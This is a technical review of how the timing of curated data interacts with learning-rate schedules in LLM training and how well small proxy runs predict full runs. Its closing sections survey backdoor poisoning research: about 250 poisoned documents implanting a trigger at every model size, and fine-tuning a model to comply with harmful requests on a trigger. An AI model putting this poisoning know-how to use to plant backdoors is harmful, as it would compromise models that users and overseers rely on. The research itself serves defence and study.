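Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing web text into a final phase of curated data can improve predictions on the curated data itself. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, including a small set of maths, code or instruction data repeated 32 times. At best, adding web text to the final phase helped as much as they would have expected from having about twice as much curated data. They also mention earlier experiments with a cosine schedule, in which placing the curated data last was worse than spreading it evenly.

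*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tests how this result depends on the learning rate in more than 250 runs on two models. One is a dense model, which uses all 630 million of its parameters for every token. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, in which a router sends each token to 8 of the 64 small subnetworks in each layer.

The researchers first trained both models on web text at a constant learning rate. They then continued training on a mixture of web text and FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. For the dense model, they used 21 billion tokens in this second stage, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% were maths. They kept the amounts of computation and maths data fixed within each comparison.

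Let T be the number of steps in the continuation, α the share of maths over the whole continuation, and γ(t) its share of the batch at step t. The average of γ(t) must equal α. The researchers used two data schedules:

- Two-Stage uses only web text until step T(1 − α/γ_end), then jumps to a maths share of γ_end and stays there.
- Zero-then-Linear uses only web text until step T(1 − 2α/γ_end), then raises the maths share in a straight line from zero to γ_end.

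In a Two-Stage run with a fixed maths budget, a more diluted final stage has to start earlier. With a 10% budget, a final stage of pure maths starts 90% of the way through the continuation, and one that is only 20% maths starts halfway through.

They combined these data schedules with three learning-rate regimes:

- The constant regime stays at the peak.
- Full decay lowers the rate in a straight line over the whole continuation.
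- Matched decay starts lowering the rate when maths data first enters.

Both decaying regimes end at 1/50 of the peak.

### The ranking reversal

Under the constant and matched regimes, the best Two-Stage run ended on pure maths at all three maths budgets. Under full decay, the best final stage was a mixture containing 20%, 40% or 70% maths, depending on the budget. At the 10% maths budget, the mixed run ended with a loss of 1.611 on held-out maths text, against 1.679 for the pure run. The choice mattered less with more maths data. At the 47.75% budget, all the tested mixtures finished within 0.007 nats of each other.

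The ranking of the two data schedules also depended on learning-rate decay. When both ended on pure maths and the budget was 10%, Zero-then-Linear had a loss 0.0185 lower than Two-Stage under full decay but 0.0065 higher at a constant rate. When the researchers instead chose the best final maths share for each schedule, Two-Stage had the lower loss under full decay too. The start time of the maths data therefore seems to matter more than whether it enters gradually.

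The average learning rate at which the model sees the maths data helps explain this. Under full decay, that average is about 7% of the peak if pure maths fills the last tenth of the continuation. It rises to about 26% if a 20% maths mixture fills the last half, so each maths token has nearly four times the influence on the parameters. At a constant rate, introducing the maths earlier doesn't increase the step size and only leaves more web training afterwards.

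Step size isn't the only factor, though. Spreading the maths data evenly over the whole continuation raised the average learning rate during training on it to 51% of the peak, but the loss under full decay was 1.620, slightly worse than with the 20% mixture.

Under full learning-rate decay, a more diluted final stage generally improved predictions on both web and maths text. At a constant learning rate, data schedules that improved predictions on maths text usually worsened them on web text.

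### When the decay should begin

The researchers next held the data schedule fixed and varied the start of the learning-rate decay in 19 sweeps across models, budgets and datasets. In every sweep, the best start they tested came well after the curated data was introduced.

The table shows the dense model with a 10% maths budget, all of it used in a final stage that contains only maths data. The average learning rates are calculated from the schedules.

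| Period of learning-rate decay | Average rate on maths data | Final maths loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of peak | 1.542 |
| Last 40% of the maths stage | 80% | 1.516 |
| Whole maths stage | 51% | 1.539 |
| Starting slightly before the maths stage | 43% | 1.551 |
| Whole continuation | 7% | 1.679 |

Some decay helps because it averages out noise, but it does most good after the model has taken large steps on the maths data.

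For the dense model, the best tested decay covered the last 40% of the maths period in Two-Stage runs and the last 20% in Zero-then-Linear runs. These are about the same number of steps, because the maths period is twice as long in Zero-then-Linear runs. For the mixture-of-experts model, the best values were 20% and 10%, respectively.

These percentages stayed the same when the continuation of the mixture-of-experts model grew from 4 to 10 billion tokens. This is encouraging for rescaled proxies, but it doesn't rule out the slow drift in Luo and colleagues' two-parameter example. Under that formula, the best share would fall by only about a quarter over such a small change in length, and most of the tested values were a factor of two apart, so the test could have missed the drift.

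Kotha and Liang's runs are an exception to the late start, because their best decay began before the curated data arrived. The decay covered the last 5% to 10% of training, while the curated data, repeats included, filled only the last 3%. That final stage lasted 32 steps, which may have been too short for a decay within it to remove much noise. With their usual 10% decay, the learning rate had also fallen to about 31% of its peak when the curated data entered. This may be why mixing web text into the final stage helped them even under WSD, since the curated data then starts earlier, at a higher learning rate.

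### A quadratic model of both schedules

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* explains the reversal using a simplified model with a quadratic bowl for the loss. Some parameters matter for both web text and maths, some only for web text, and some only for maths. Web batches have no systematic effect on the maths-only parameters, but noise from those batches still moves them randomly.

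Take one maths-only parameter that starts at distance θ₀ from its best value. Let λ be the curvature of the loss in that direction, ν the variance of the gradient noise and h a constant for the time between updates. The parameter's contribution to the expected final loss is

½ λθ₀² e^(−2λR(0)) + ½ hλν ∫ η(s)² e^(−2λR(s)) ds

The integral runs over the whole continuation. R(s), the integral of η(t)γ(t) dt from s to the end, is the total learning rate applied to the maths data after time s. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the second is leftover noise. Maths training after time s reduces the noise that entered at time s.

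At a constant learning rate, R(0) depends only on the amount of maths data, so moving that data doesn't change the first term. Putting it all at the end makes R(s) as large as possible at every moment and removes the most noise, so the best data schedule switches abruptly to pure maths.

When the learning rate decays, moving some maths data earlier means the model trains on it at a higher learning rate. This raises R(0), so the model learns more, but leaves less maths training to remove later noise. For linear decay, the paper proves that a pure final stage is not optimal under certain conditions, which amount to the learning rate being below about 63% of its peak when maths enters. In the full-decay experiments, it had fallen to 12%, 26% or 49% of its peak, depending on the budget, and a mixture performed best each time.

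With further assumptions about the data and a long enough run, the optimal data schedule under full decay has three stages. It begins with web text, moves to a mixture whose maths share rises as the learning rate falls, and ends on pure maths. By a separate theorem, if a run switches abruptly to pure maths, the maths budget is small and the run is long, it is best to start decaying the learning rate after the switch, as in the 19 sweeps.

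The model omits an important effect, the forgetting that occurs when new data contradicts old data. In the model, web text can disturb the maths-only parameters through noise but never pulls them towards different values. The model also uses plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. Its agreement with experiment makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish that noise is the main reason to put curated data last.

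### When high quality means less noise

In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the problem with a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls over a training run. They treat high-quality data as data with less label noise, and vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate constant. They treat raising the batch size as equivalent to lowering the learning rate because a larger batch averages out more noise.

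Up to constant factors, the expected excess loss after training time t is

t^(−s) + η ∫ K(t − τ) · σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ

The first term shrinks as the model learns, at a speed set by s. The second term adds up past noise, where σ² is the noise in the data at time τ and b is the batch size at that time. The factor K shrinks as the noise gets older, so recent noise counts most.

With a constant batch size, it is best to put the cleanest data last. But the increasing batch-size schedule that is optimal when noise is the main obstacle makes the position of the clean data irrelevant, because the larger batches already suppress late noise. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' result, although in their case the advantage of placing clean data last disappears because its updates become too weak.

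When noise limits progress, the best plan is to cut the batch size as clean data arrives, which allows more updates from the same number of tokens. When slow learning limits progress, the best plan is to use small batches for most of the run, put the clean data last and raise the batch size only near the end.

Zhu and colleagues combined these ideas into a schedule that drops the batch size, holds it and then raises it. They tested it by continuing to train a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 108 billion tokens of curated data. The model averaged 51.46 on 14 benchmarks with this schedule, compared with 49.76 with WSD and 48.48 with cosine.

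In another of their experiments, changing the data reversed the ranking of the schedules. On ordinary pretraining data, steadily raising the batch size scored 33.79 and dropping it first scored 33.24, but on curated data dropping it first scored higher, 49.07 against 47.71. Extra updates alone don't explain the higher score on curated data, because a constant small batch made more updates than either schedule and scored only 46.94. A developer who tuned the schedule on ordinary data would have chosen the wrong one for mid-training.

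The formula is less convincing as an account of what a model learns from curated data. Its first term doesn't depend on data quality, so in the formula clean data only reduces noise and never adds knowledge that ordinary text lacks. That assumption is more reasonable for a cleaner sample of the same web text than for maths or code.

### Curated data under cosine and WSD

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The team compared cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without a higher proportion of curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with the extra curated data had the best average score, 38.10. Under cosine, the extra curated data slightly lowered the score.

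The choice of schedule determined whether the late curated data helped, but a separate comparison of schedules alone did not show this. On a 100-million-parameter model, cosine, linear and WSD schedules all ended with nearly the same loss and similar benchmark scores.

The team suspects that the model needs time to adapt to a new mixture and that cosine decay leaves the learning rate too low for this. This is plausible given how much the schedules differ late in training. If both end at a tenth of the peak rate, the rate over the last tenth of training averages about 11% of the peak under cosine and 55% under WSD with a straight-line decay over that period. The team has not yet tested the explanation, and the cosine result is a small difference from one comparison.

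### Proxy runs that would pick the wrong plan

Few of these experiments were designed to test a proxy against a full run, but pairs of results can serve as such a test. Each proxy in the table differs from the planned run in a way that could easily happen in practice.

| Decision | Proxy | Planned run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sort by quality | Constant rate | WSD | Overstates the benefit of sorting |
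| Whether to end on pure maths | Constant rate | Full decay | Favours pure maths when a mixture is better |
| Whether to end on pure maths | Full decay | Matched decay | Favours a mixture when pure maths is better |
| Whether to add curated data late | Cosine | WSD | Rejects data that would help |
| Whether to fold the data | Low peak rate | High peak rate | Favours folding when it doesn't help |

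A truncated proxy often amounts to a test at a constant learning rate, and its error can go in either direction. If the tester compresses the sorted data so that the proxy still trains on the full range from worst to best, the proxy overstates the benefit of sorting. If the proxy follows the full run's order and stops early, it trains on only the worst documents and probably makes sorting look harmful.

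A proxy with a different architecture can also mislead developers. For Two-Stage runs with 25% maths, matched decay did better than a constant rate in the dense model (1.448 against 1.472), but the constant rate did better in the mixture-of-experts model with the 10-billion-token continuation (1.511 against 1.523). The models also differed in size, batch size and amount of pretraining, so the cause is unclear. Still, a developer who used the dense model as a proxy would have picked the worse of these two schedules for the larger mixture-of-experts model.

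A dense proxy has no router, so it would also miss a routing problem. An abrupt switch to maths data caused a sharp spike in the imbalance between the experts' workloads, and introducing the data gradually largely avoided this.

Some results from smaller runs did hold in larger models. Kotha and Liang found that replay helped by a similar amount in models up to four times larger, and they suggest tuning the data schedule on a small model. Zhu and colleagues' batch-size schedule improved both a 600-million-parameter dense model and the 15-billion-parameter one on the same public data, although the gain was 3.27 points in the small model and 5.25 in the large one. In each case, the smaller model went through a complete schedule, including the final decay.

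A proxy is therefore more reliable when it keeps the curated data and the decay in the same relative positions as the full run and uses a well-tuned peak learning rate. Short annealing tests that start from a real checkpoint can preserve part of this arrangement, and the optimizer's settings may help predict where data will have the most influence. But the evidence that the best arrangement stays the same in longer runs covers only a 2.5-fold increase in length, far less than the increase from the LLM-jp-4 team's proxy to its full run.

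## Predicting which part of training a model retains

Because changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse which data order works best, developers would benefit from knowing in advance which part of a run the model will retain best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that a few training settings are often enough to predict this. Its results are the strongest evidence that a small run can reproduce an order effect found in a large one, provided the tester matches the right quantities between the two.

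### The training re-evaluation curve

An ordinary training curve plots the loss on each batch when the model first sees it. Bergsma and colleagues instead run the finished model on every training batch again and plot the loss by when the batch appeared. If b(t) is the batch at step t and θ(T) stands for the parameters after the last step, the training re-evaluation curve is

L_re(t) = L(b(t); θ(T))

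Every batch comes from the same shuffled mixture, so on average no part of the run has harder text than another. The curve would therefore be flat if the model retained everything equally well. It usually starts high, because the finished model does little better on early batches than on text it has never seen, and dips later in the run.

The researchers hypothesized that the bottom of the valley is the best place for a limited supply of good data. They tested this on 610-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, with 45 billion from general text and 5 billion from a blend containing 30% GitHub code, a source missing from the general text. Ten models each saw the blend in a different tenth of the run. They repeated the sweep under three learning-rate schedules and compared the models' losses on held-out text from the blend.

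Under each schedule, the best tenth was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The most informative case is a step schedule, which holds the peak rate for most of the first 70% of training and then drops to 1% of the peak. The code blend helped most when it came before the drop, and the re-evaluation curve rises after it. The ordinary training loss keeps falling after the drop, which wrongly suggests saving the best data for that period. Under linear decay to zero, the lowest tenth was the last one, so the curve merely matched the usual practice of saving good data for the end.

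All 30 models did better on the code blend than a model trained only on general text, but only the best placement under each schedule beat spreading the code blend evenly through the run. A developer who can't predict the valley may therefore do better to spread the data evenly. Good placement also made the models worse on general text. They did worst when the code blend filled the bottom of the valley, because it displaced general text from the part of training they would have retained best.

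### How AdamW averages past updates

A developer needs the curve before the full run, when there is no finished model to re-evaluate. The prediction starts from AdamW's update rule:

θ(t) = [1 − η(t)λ] · θ(t−1) − η(t) · u(t)

η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and u(t) is a smoothed gradient divided by its typical size. Each step shrinks the existing parameters by the factor 1 − ηλ and adds a new update.

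Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that this makes the parameters an exponential moving average. If α(t) stands for η(t)λ and x(t) for −u(t)/λ, the same rule becomes

θ(t) = [1 − α(t)] · θ(t−1) + α(t) · x(t)

This is the standard formula for a running average that takes in a new value x(t). In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues extended it to learning rates that change during training. The update from step i enters the average with weight η(i)λ, and every later step j multiplies that weight by 1 − η(j)λ. By the end of the run, its weight is

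c(i) = η(i)λ · [1 − η(i+1)λ] · [1 − η(i+2)λ] · … · [1 − η(T)λ]

The first factor favours retention of data that the model sees at a high learning rate, while the remaining factors favour retention of data followed by little training at a high rate.

The step schedule shows how these factors combine. Suppose ηλT is 3 at the peak rate, where T is the number of steps. The steps after the drop are so small that an update made just before it keeps 99% of its weight. The run's last update enters with 1/100 of the peak weight, so the update before the drop counts about 99 times as much.

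The optimizer timescale measures how far back the average reaches, as a share of the run:

τ = 1/(ηλT)

For a decaying schedule, η is the peak learning rate. Because T equals the number of training tokens D divided by the batch size B, τ also equals B/(ηλD). When τ is small, the final parameters mostly reflect recent updates.

As weight decay approaches zero, the weights c(i) take the shape of the learning-rate schedule. The summed learning rate, used as a rough measure of influence in the earlier triangle example, is this special case. In a very short run, c(i) nearly follows the schedule even with weight decay, because there are too few steps for the shrinking to build up.

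### A proxy run a tenth as long

Suppose a full run has a constant learning rate and ηλT equals 3. An update made a fraction s of the way through the run ends with e^(−3(1−s)) times the weight of the last update. At s = 0.1, that factor is e^(−2.7), or about 7%.

Suppose a tester keeps the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size but trains for a tenth as many steps. ηλT falls to 0.3, and an update 10% of the way through keeps e^(−0.27), or about 76%, of the weight of the last one. Raising the weight decay tenfold brings ηλT back to 3 and restores the match with the longer run.

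| | Full run | Proxy, same settings | Proxy, tenfold weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ηλT | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Relative weight of an update at 10% | 7% | 76% | 7% |
| Relative weight of an update at 50% | 22% | 86% | 22% |
| What remains of the starting parameters | 5% | 74% | 5% |

The unadjusted proxy gives the early update about eleven times as much relative weight as the full run does, even though the learning rate is constant and both runs see the data in the same relative order.

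Wang and Aitchison reached the same adjustment by searching for the weight decay that gave the best model. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, half and all of a text dataset. The best weight decay fell as the dataset grew, while the best timescale, measured in passes over the dataset, stayed fairly stable. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Their rule is to set weight decay in inverse proportion to dataset size, so a run on a tenth of the data uses ten times the weight decay.

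The Cerebras group later found that in language-model pretraining, the best τ falls as tokens per parameter rise. A short proxy run of the same model may therefore score worse with the full run's τ than with its own best τ. I would accept the worse score when testing data order, since the purpose is to weight early and late data as the full run will.

A tester can also adjust the learning rate. Under the rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, a run a tenth as long uses a peak learning rate about three times as high. Weight decay then needs to rise only about threefold to keep τ the same.

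Matching τ matches only the relative weights of the updates in the average. Each AdamW step moves the parameters by roughly the learning rate, so at the same learning rate, a tenth as many steps can move them only about a tenth as far. Bergsma and colleagues note in *Straight to Zero* that extra weight decay doesn't make up for this, because it also scales down each update's contribution to the average.

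### Why early updates lose their value

The weights c(i) alone overstate how much the model retains from early training. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell, late peaks in the weights produced clear dips in the re-evaluation curve, but early peaks had much less effect.

They attribute this to "minimizer drift." An update improves predictions on its batch given the parameters at that point in training. By the end of training the parameters have changed, and the same update may no longer help with that batch or may even increase its loss.

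To account for drift, they multiply the weight by a power of s, the fraction of training completed:

predicted curve(s) = 1 − c(s)^p · s^m

Both the weights and the curve are on a normalised scale, where 1 means no visible retention. The researchers fix p at 0.5, and m controls how strongly the formula discounts early training. They calculate m from τ and tokens per parameter using a power law fitted to 111-million-parameter models. A shorter timescale or more tokens per parameter gives a larger m, so the model retains less from early training.

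This correction narrows the gap between the two runs in the constant-rate example. If m were 1 in both, the predicted dip at the 10% mark would be 2.6% as deep as the dip at the end in the full run, and 8.7% as deep in the unadjusted proxy. The proxy would still exaggerate the effect of early data, but by a factor of about three instead of eleven.

The researchers also compared two 3.9-billion-parameter models with the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size. One started from random parameters and the other from a trained checkpoint. Both had the same weights c(i), but the re-evaluation curve of the model that started from the checkpoint followed them closely throughout, while the other model's curve did so only near the end. Drift would produce this difference, since a trained model has less far to move.

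### Agreement across a thousandfold change in compute

The main study covers 578 re-evaluation curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. On a 610-million-parameter model, the researchers varied τ by changing learning rate, weight decay and batch size in separate sweeps. Curves with the same τ had very similar shapes, whichever setting produced it. A larger τ moved the valley earlier.

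The curve's shape also held across model sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter and matching τ, a 3.3-billion-parameter model had nearly the same curve as a 111-million-parameter one, with a valley of similar depth, despite using about 1,000 times as much training compute.

The formula fitted to the smallest models also worked on larger ones, with a correlation of 96.6% to 98.7% between predicted and measured curves at every size up to 3.3 billion parameters. Using one fixed value of m for all runs lowered the correlation at 610 million parameters from 98.4% to 84.1%. Much of the curve's shape is therefore predictable from the weights alone, and adjusting for τ and tokens per parameter supplies most of the remaining accuracy.

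The learning-rate schedule has to match as well. A formula fitted to runs with linear decay reached 94.2% on runs with cosine decay, and refitting it to cosine runs raised this to 97.8%. A developer can also skip the formula, train a smaller model with the same schedule, τ and tokens per parameter, and measure its curve directly. A model with a tenth of the parameters would then train on a tenth of the tokens, using roughly 1/100 of the compute.

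Running the full-sized model for a tenth of the time also cuts tokens per parameter to a tenth. In the experiments, fewer tokens per parameter moved the valley slightly earlier and made it deeper. A short run of the full-sized model would therefore tend to exaggerate how much the position of the data matters, even with the right τ.

Mixture-of-experts models need a similar adjustment, because each expert trains on only some of the tokens, which lowers its ratio of tokens to parameters. When researchers split the layers of a 111-million-parameter model into up to 32 experts, the valley came earlier and was deeper with more experts. The original formula predicted m fairly well once they used the lower ratio. A dense proxy trained on the same total number of tokens would show the valley too late.

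The agreement fails when batches are very large. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding examples to each batch brings sharply diminishing returns. At nearly four times the estimated critical size, the curve had a clearly different shape even though τ was the same.

### Linear decay to zero and the Llama 3 anneal

Under linear decay to zero, the re-evaluation curve turns upward at the very end of training. The last tenth was still the best of the ten positions in the placement test, but developers often have far less curated data than would fill a tenth of the run. If they put a small amount in the last 1%, the model trains on it at an average of about 0.5% of the peak learning rate, so a slightly earlier position should work better. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma et al.) points out that cosine decay to zero reaches tiny steps even sooner.

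Bergsma and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain a result from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports tests of annealing on the training sets of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder one. Annealing improved the 8-billion-parameter model's validation results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta took this as a sign that the larger model already reasoned well enough without examples from the benchmarks.

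Bergsma and colleagues point to the learning-rate schedule instead. By the end of the large model's main run, the learning rate had fallen to 1% of its peak. The final anneal then took it to zero over 40 million tokens, which is only about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. Together, those steps could move the parameters only about 1/80 as far as one step at the peak rate, so the model would retain almost nothing from the maths examples.

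This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the separate GSM8K test on the large model was similar in length and starting learning rate to the production run's 40-million-token anneal. The production run did not include the benchmark training sets, and Meta's report doesn't give the length or starting learning rate of the test. If the test was much longer or began at a higher rate, the explanation may fail.

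Meta's explanation is also incomplete, because the finished 405-billion-parameter model still had room to improve on MATH. It scored 73.8% there, compared with a near-ceiling 96.8% on GSM8K. Repeating the test with a longer anneal from a higher learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations. If the schedule was responsible, the small model was a poor guide because the two tests weighted the maths data very differently, and model size mattered little.

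Bergsma and colleagues also compared their predictions with other published training plans. Steven Feng and colleagues had found that an 8-billion-parameter model did best when its high-quality blend filled the last 40% of training, which matches the predicted valley. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used its best data for only the last 5.7%, which is also consistent with the formula because it predicts a much narrower valley for that model. The first match is stronger evidence because Feng's team had tested several starting points. Bergsma's team did not retrain any of these models.

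### Placing maths data in a 3.9-billion-parameter model

The largest direct test of placement used a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had trained on about 900 billion tokens while its learning rate decayed linearly to zero. The researchers raised the learning rate again and trained for another 18 billion tokens. They inserted 1.3 billion tokens from a blend with extra maths either a little past halfway through this continuation or at the end.

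The earlier placement gave a lower loss on held-out maths text at all three peak learning rates tested. The gains were small, as expected given that the inserted data made up only 0.14% of all training. At the highest learning rate, the model was worse on maths text after the continuation than before it, even with the earlier placement.

This is stronger evidence for the re-evaluation curve than for proxy runs. The researchers chose the earlier position after measuring the curve of an ordinary continuation of the same model, and they compared only two positions. In a separate run, they used a predicted curve to place the maths data about 97% of the way through the original training. That run matched the best continuation, but they report no run with the data at other points in the original training. No experiment used a small model's curve to choose a position in a much larger model and then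 checked that choice against a full sweep of positions.

Drift may also explain why the FineMath experiments and the code-blend test appear to conflict. In the FineMath experiments, when the learning rate decayed throughout a continuation, spreading the maths data evenly worked better than saving it all for the last tenth. In the code-blend test, which used linear decay to zero, saving the code for the last tenth worked better than spreading it evenly. The maths experiments continued from a trained model, where early updates stay useful for longer, while the code-blend models started from random parameters. This explanation is a guess, because the datasets and the proportions of maths or code also differed, but it suggests that a proxy trained from scratch is a poor substitute for a continuation from a checkpoint.

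### When loss curves coincide

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that the same three quantities control the shape of the ordinary training curve. They divided each curve by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Curves for models with the same schedule, τ and tokens per parameter nearly coincided at sizes from about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They call this collapse. Curves from Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in τ and tokens per parameter, don't collapse.

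Collapse can make truncated proxy runs more reliable. Developers who compare batch sizes usually leave weight decay fixed, which changes τ from run to run. The loss curves then cross during training, so the batch size with the lowest loss halfway through may not have the lowest loss at the end. When the researchers adjusted weight decay to hold τ constant, the curves kept their order, and the best batch size was clear after 25% of training.

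Some comparisons, such as a search for the best weight decay, have to change τ. For these, Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the curve's shape to small models and used it to predict the final loss of partly trained large ones. The predictions identified a near-optimal weight decay after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

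Developers can also use a small run to find faults in a large one. The loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparing its loss curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model put the start of the problem near 60%, around the time the run restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error that appeared only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes.

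Collapse was imperfect at 234 tokens per parameter. The larger models' training loss fell below the forecast late in the run, while their loss on held-out text stayed close to it. A smaller model with matching settings would not have shown this late drop in training loss.

### Average loss and rare behaviour

The re-evaluation curve assumes that the data stays the same throughout training, but a curriculum changes it on purpose. In the 3.9-billion-parameter continuation, the loss on the inserted maths data closely followed the ordinary curve at the same positions. However, this check covered only six combinations of position and learning rate, and the maths blend still contained a lot of ordinary text. Later data that contradicts earlier data might make the model forget the earlier data faster than the curve predicts.

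The formula predicts where the valley lies but not how deep it is. Knowing the depth would not be enough to choose between learning-rate schedules, because in the continuation the highest learning rate gave both the deepest valley and the worst loss on held-out maths text. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised more of the examples but learned less that carried over to new ones.

A finished model's high loss on an early batch also doesn't prove that the batch had little influence. The batch may have changed the path of later training without making the model better at predicting that text. The weighted-average formula leaves this effect out. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness mention a separate influence-tracing method that identified a high-impact period during warmup, where their own curves show little retention.

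Other measures of retention can also give conflicting results. Earlier researchers found that training order had little effect on which passages the Pythia models could repeat word for word. Bergsma and colleagues argue that exact repetition is too coarse a measure to pick up smaller changes in loss. If they are right, a prediction about average loss need not hold for every kind of learned behaviour.

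The placement tests measured only loss on held-out text, not rare or triggered behaviour. Each batch in the 610-million-parameter test contained about a million tokens, and the plotted curves average over many batches, so a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents could leave them visibly unchanged. The formula might still help someone choose where to place those documents, since it needs only settings known before training, but the researchers did not test whether it holds for backdoors.

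## Poisoned examples at the start, throughout or at the end of training

Researchers who study backdoors in language models test for the backdoors directly instead of relying on average loss. They usually train on poisoned examples, which openly pair a trigger with the planted behaviour, unlike the untampered pictures used to backdoor image classifiers. They can put a known number of these examples anywhere in a run and measure how position and learning rate change the attack success rate.

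*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the broadest set of such experiments. Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, intended to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The larger models trained on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

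The backdoor also appeared after a similar fraction of training in each run. The results of a small run were therefore quite a good guide to those of a run with more than 20 times as much data.

This depends on how the tester builds the small dataset, though. If the tester shrinks the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset to the size used for the 600-million-parameter model by sampling documents at random, the sample would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents. That is far fewer than the 100 that already failed, so the proxy run would almost certainly look clean. To forecast correctly, the tester has to keep all 250, which requires knowing which documents are poisoned.

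Larger models were trained on more clean text, which diluted the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples. To test the effect of dilution alone, the researchers trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. Changing the amount made little difference.

The content of the poisoned examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed in three fine-tuning settings with an 8-billion-parameter model. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used.

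### Early and late checkpoints of Pythia

To test the timing of poisoning within pretraining, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from checkpoints 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through its 143,000 steps. They trained each checkpoint on batches containing only poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three runs used the same low learning rate, taken from the end of the original schedule.

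Each checkpoint acquired a strong backdoor after four batches. When the researchers used each checkpoint's original learning rate instead, it still took about four batches, although the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the rate was higher. The amount of clean text the model had already seen therefore seemed to have little effect.

However, each batch held 1,024 examples, so the test couldn't distinguish a checkpoint that needed 50 poisoned examples from one that needed 500. The test also measured the backdoor immediately, so it shows how quickly a model learns the backdoor at each stage, but not how much of it the finished model would keep.

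Spacing had a clearer effect. In runs that mixed poisoned and clean examples, the total number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, but the model needed more of them when they filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, and putting the same examples into fewer batches provides fewer of those steps.

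### Twenty examples at the start or end of fine-tuning

The clearest position effects came from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. An equal number of examples showed refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the rest of the data was harmless.

With shuffled data, the amount of clean data hardly mattered. If β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the whole dataset, the researchers' fitted formula for the attack success rate is

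success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four. Other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

The researchers then put the poisoned examples and their matching refusals together at the start or end of the run:

| Position | Constant learning rate | Linear decay |
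|---|---|---|
| Shuffled throughout | Most successful | About as successful |
| All at the start | 20 examples enough, by one account | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | 20 examples fail, 100 or more work | Largely fails |

Surprisingly, 20 poisoned examples at the end of training failed to implant the backdoor under a constant learning rate, even though no later training could overwrite them. Souly and colleagues conclude that the harmless fine-tuning beforehand must make the backdoor harder to learn. In support, they found that fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end of a 1,000-example run than at the end of a 10,000-example run. They have no good explanation for why the earlier fine-tuning has this effect.

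The optimizer may be part of the reason. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32. If the fine-tuning used Adam with its usual settings, only a tenth of each gradient's influence would be applied in the step that computes it, and the rest would be spread over later steps. At the end of a run, training would stop before most of the rest was applied. At the start, Adam scales up its first steps to correct for this delay, and later steps apply the remaining influence. This is at most a partial explanation, because it wouldn't obviously account for the difference between the short and long runs.

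The paper gives conflicting accounts of placing poisoned examples at the start of training. In its main discussion of ordering, it reports that 20 such examples are enough to implant the backdoor and that later harmless training doesn't completely remove it. In its plot captions, it describes start placement as "mostly ineffective" in runs of both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. In another test, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

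Run length may reconcile these statements. If the backdoor fades gradually, it could be strong just after the model learns it, weaker several thousand examples later and nearly gone after 100,000. Whether poisoning at the start "works" would then depend on when the model is tested and how much success counts as working. Fading does not easily explain why the captions report the same result for the 1,000-example runs, which leave little time for it. But if the full run continues on clean data for much longer than the proxy, the proxy will probably overstate the lasting effect of early poison.

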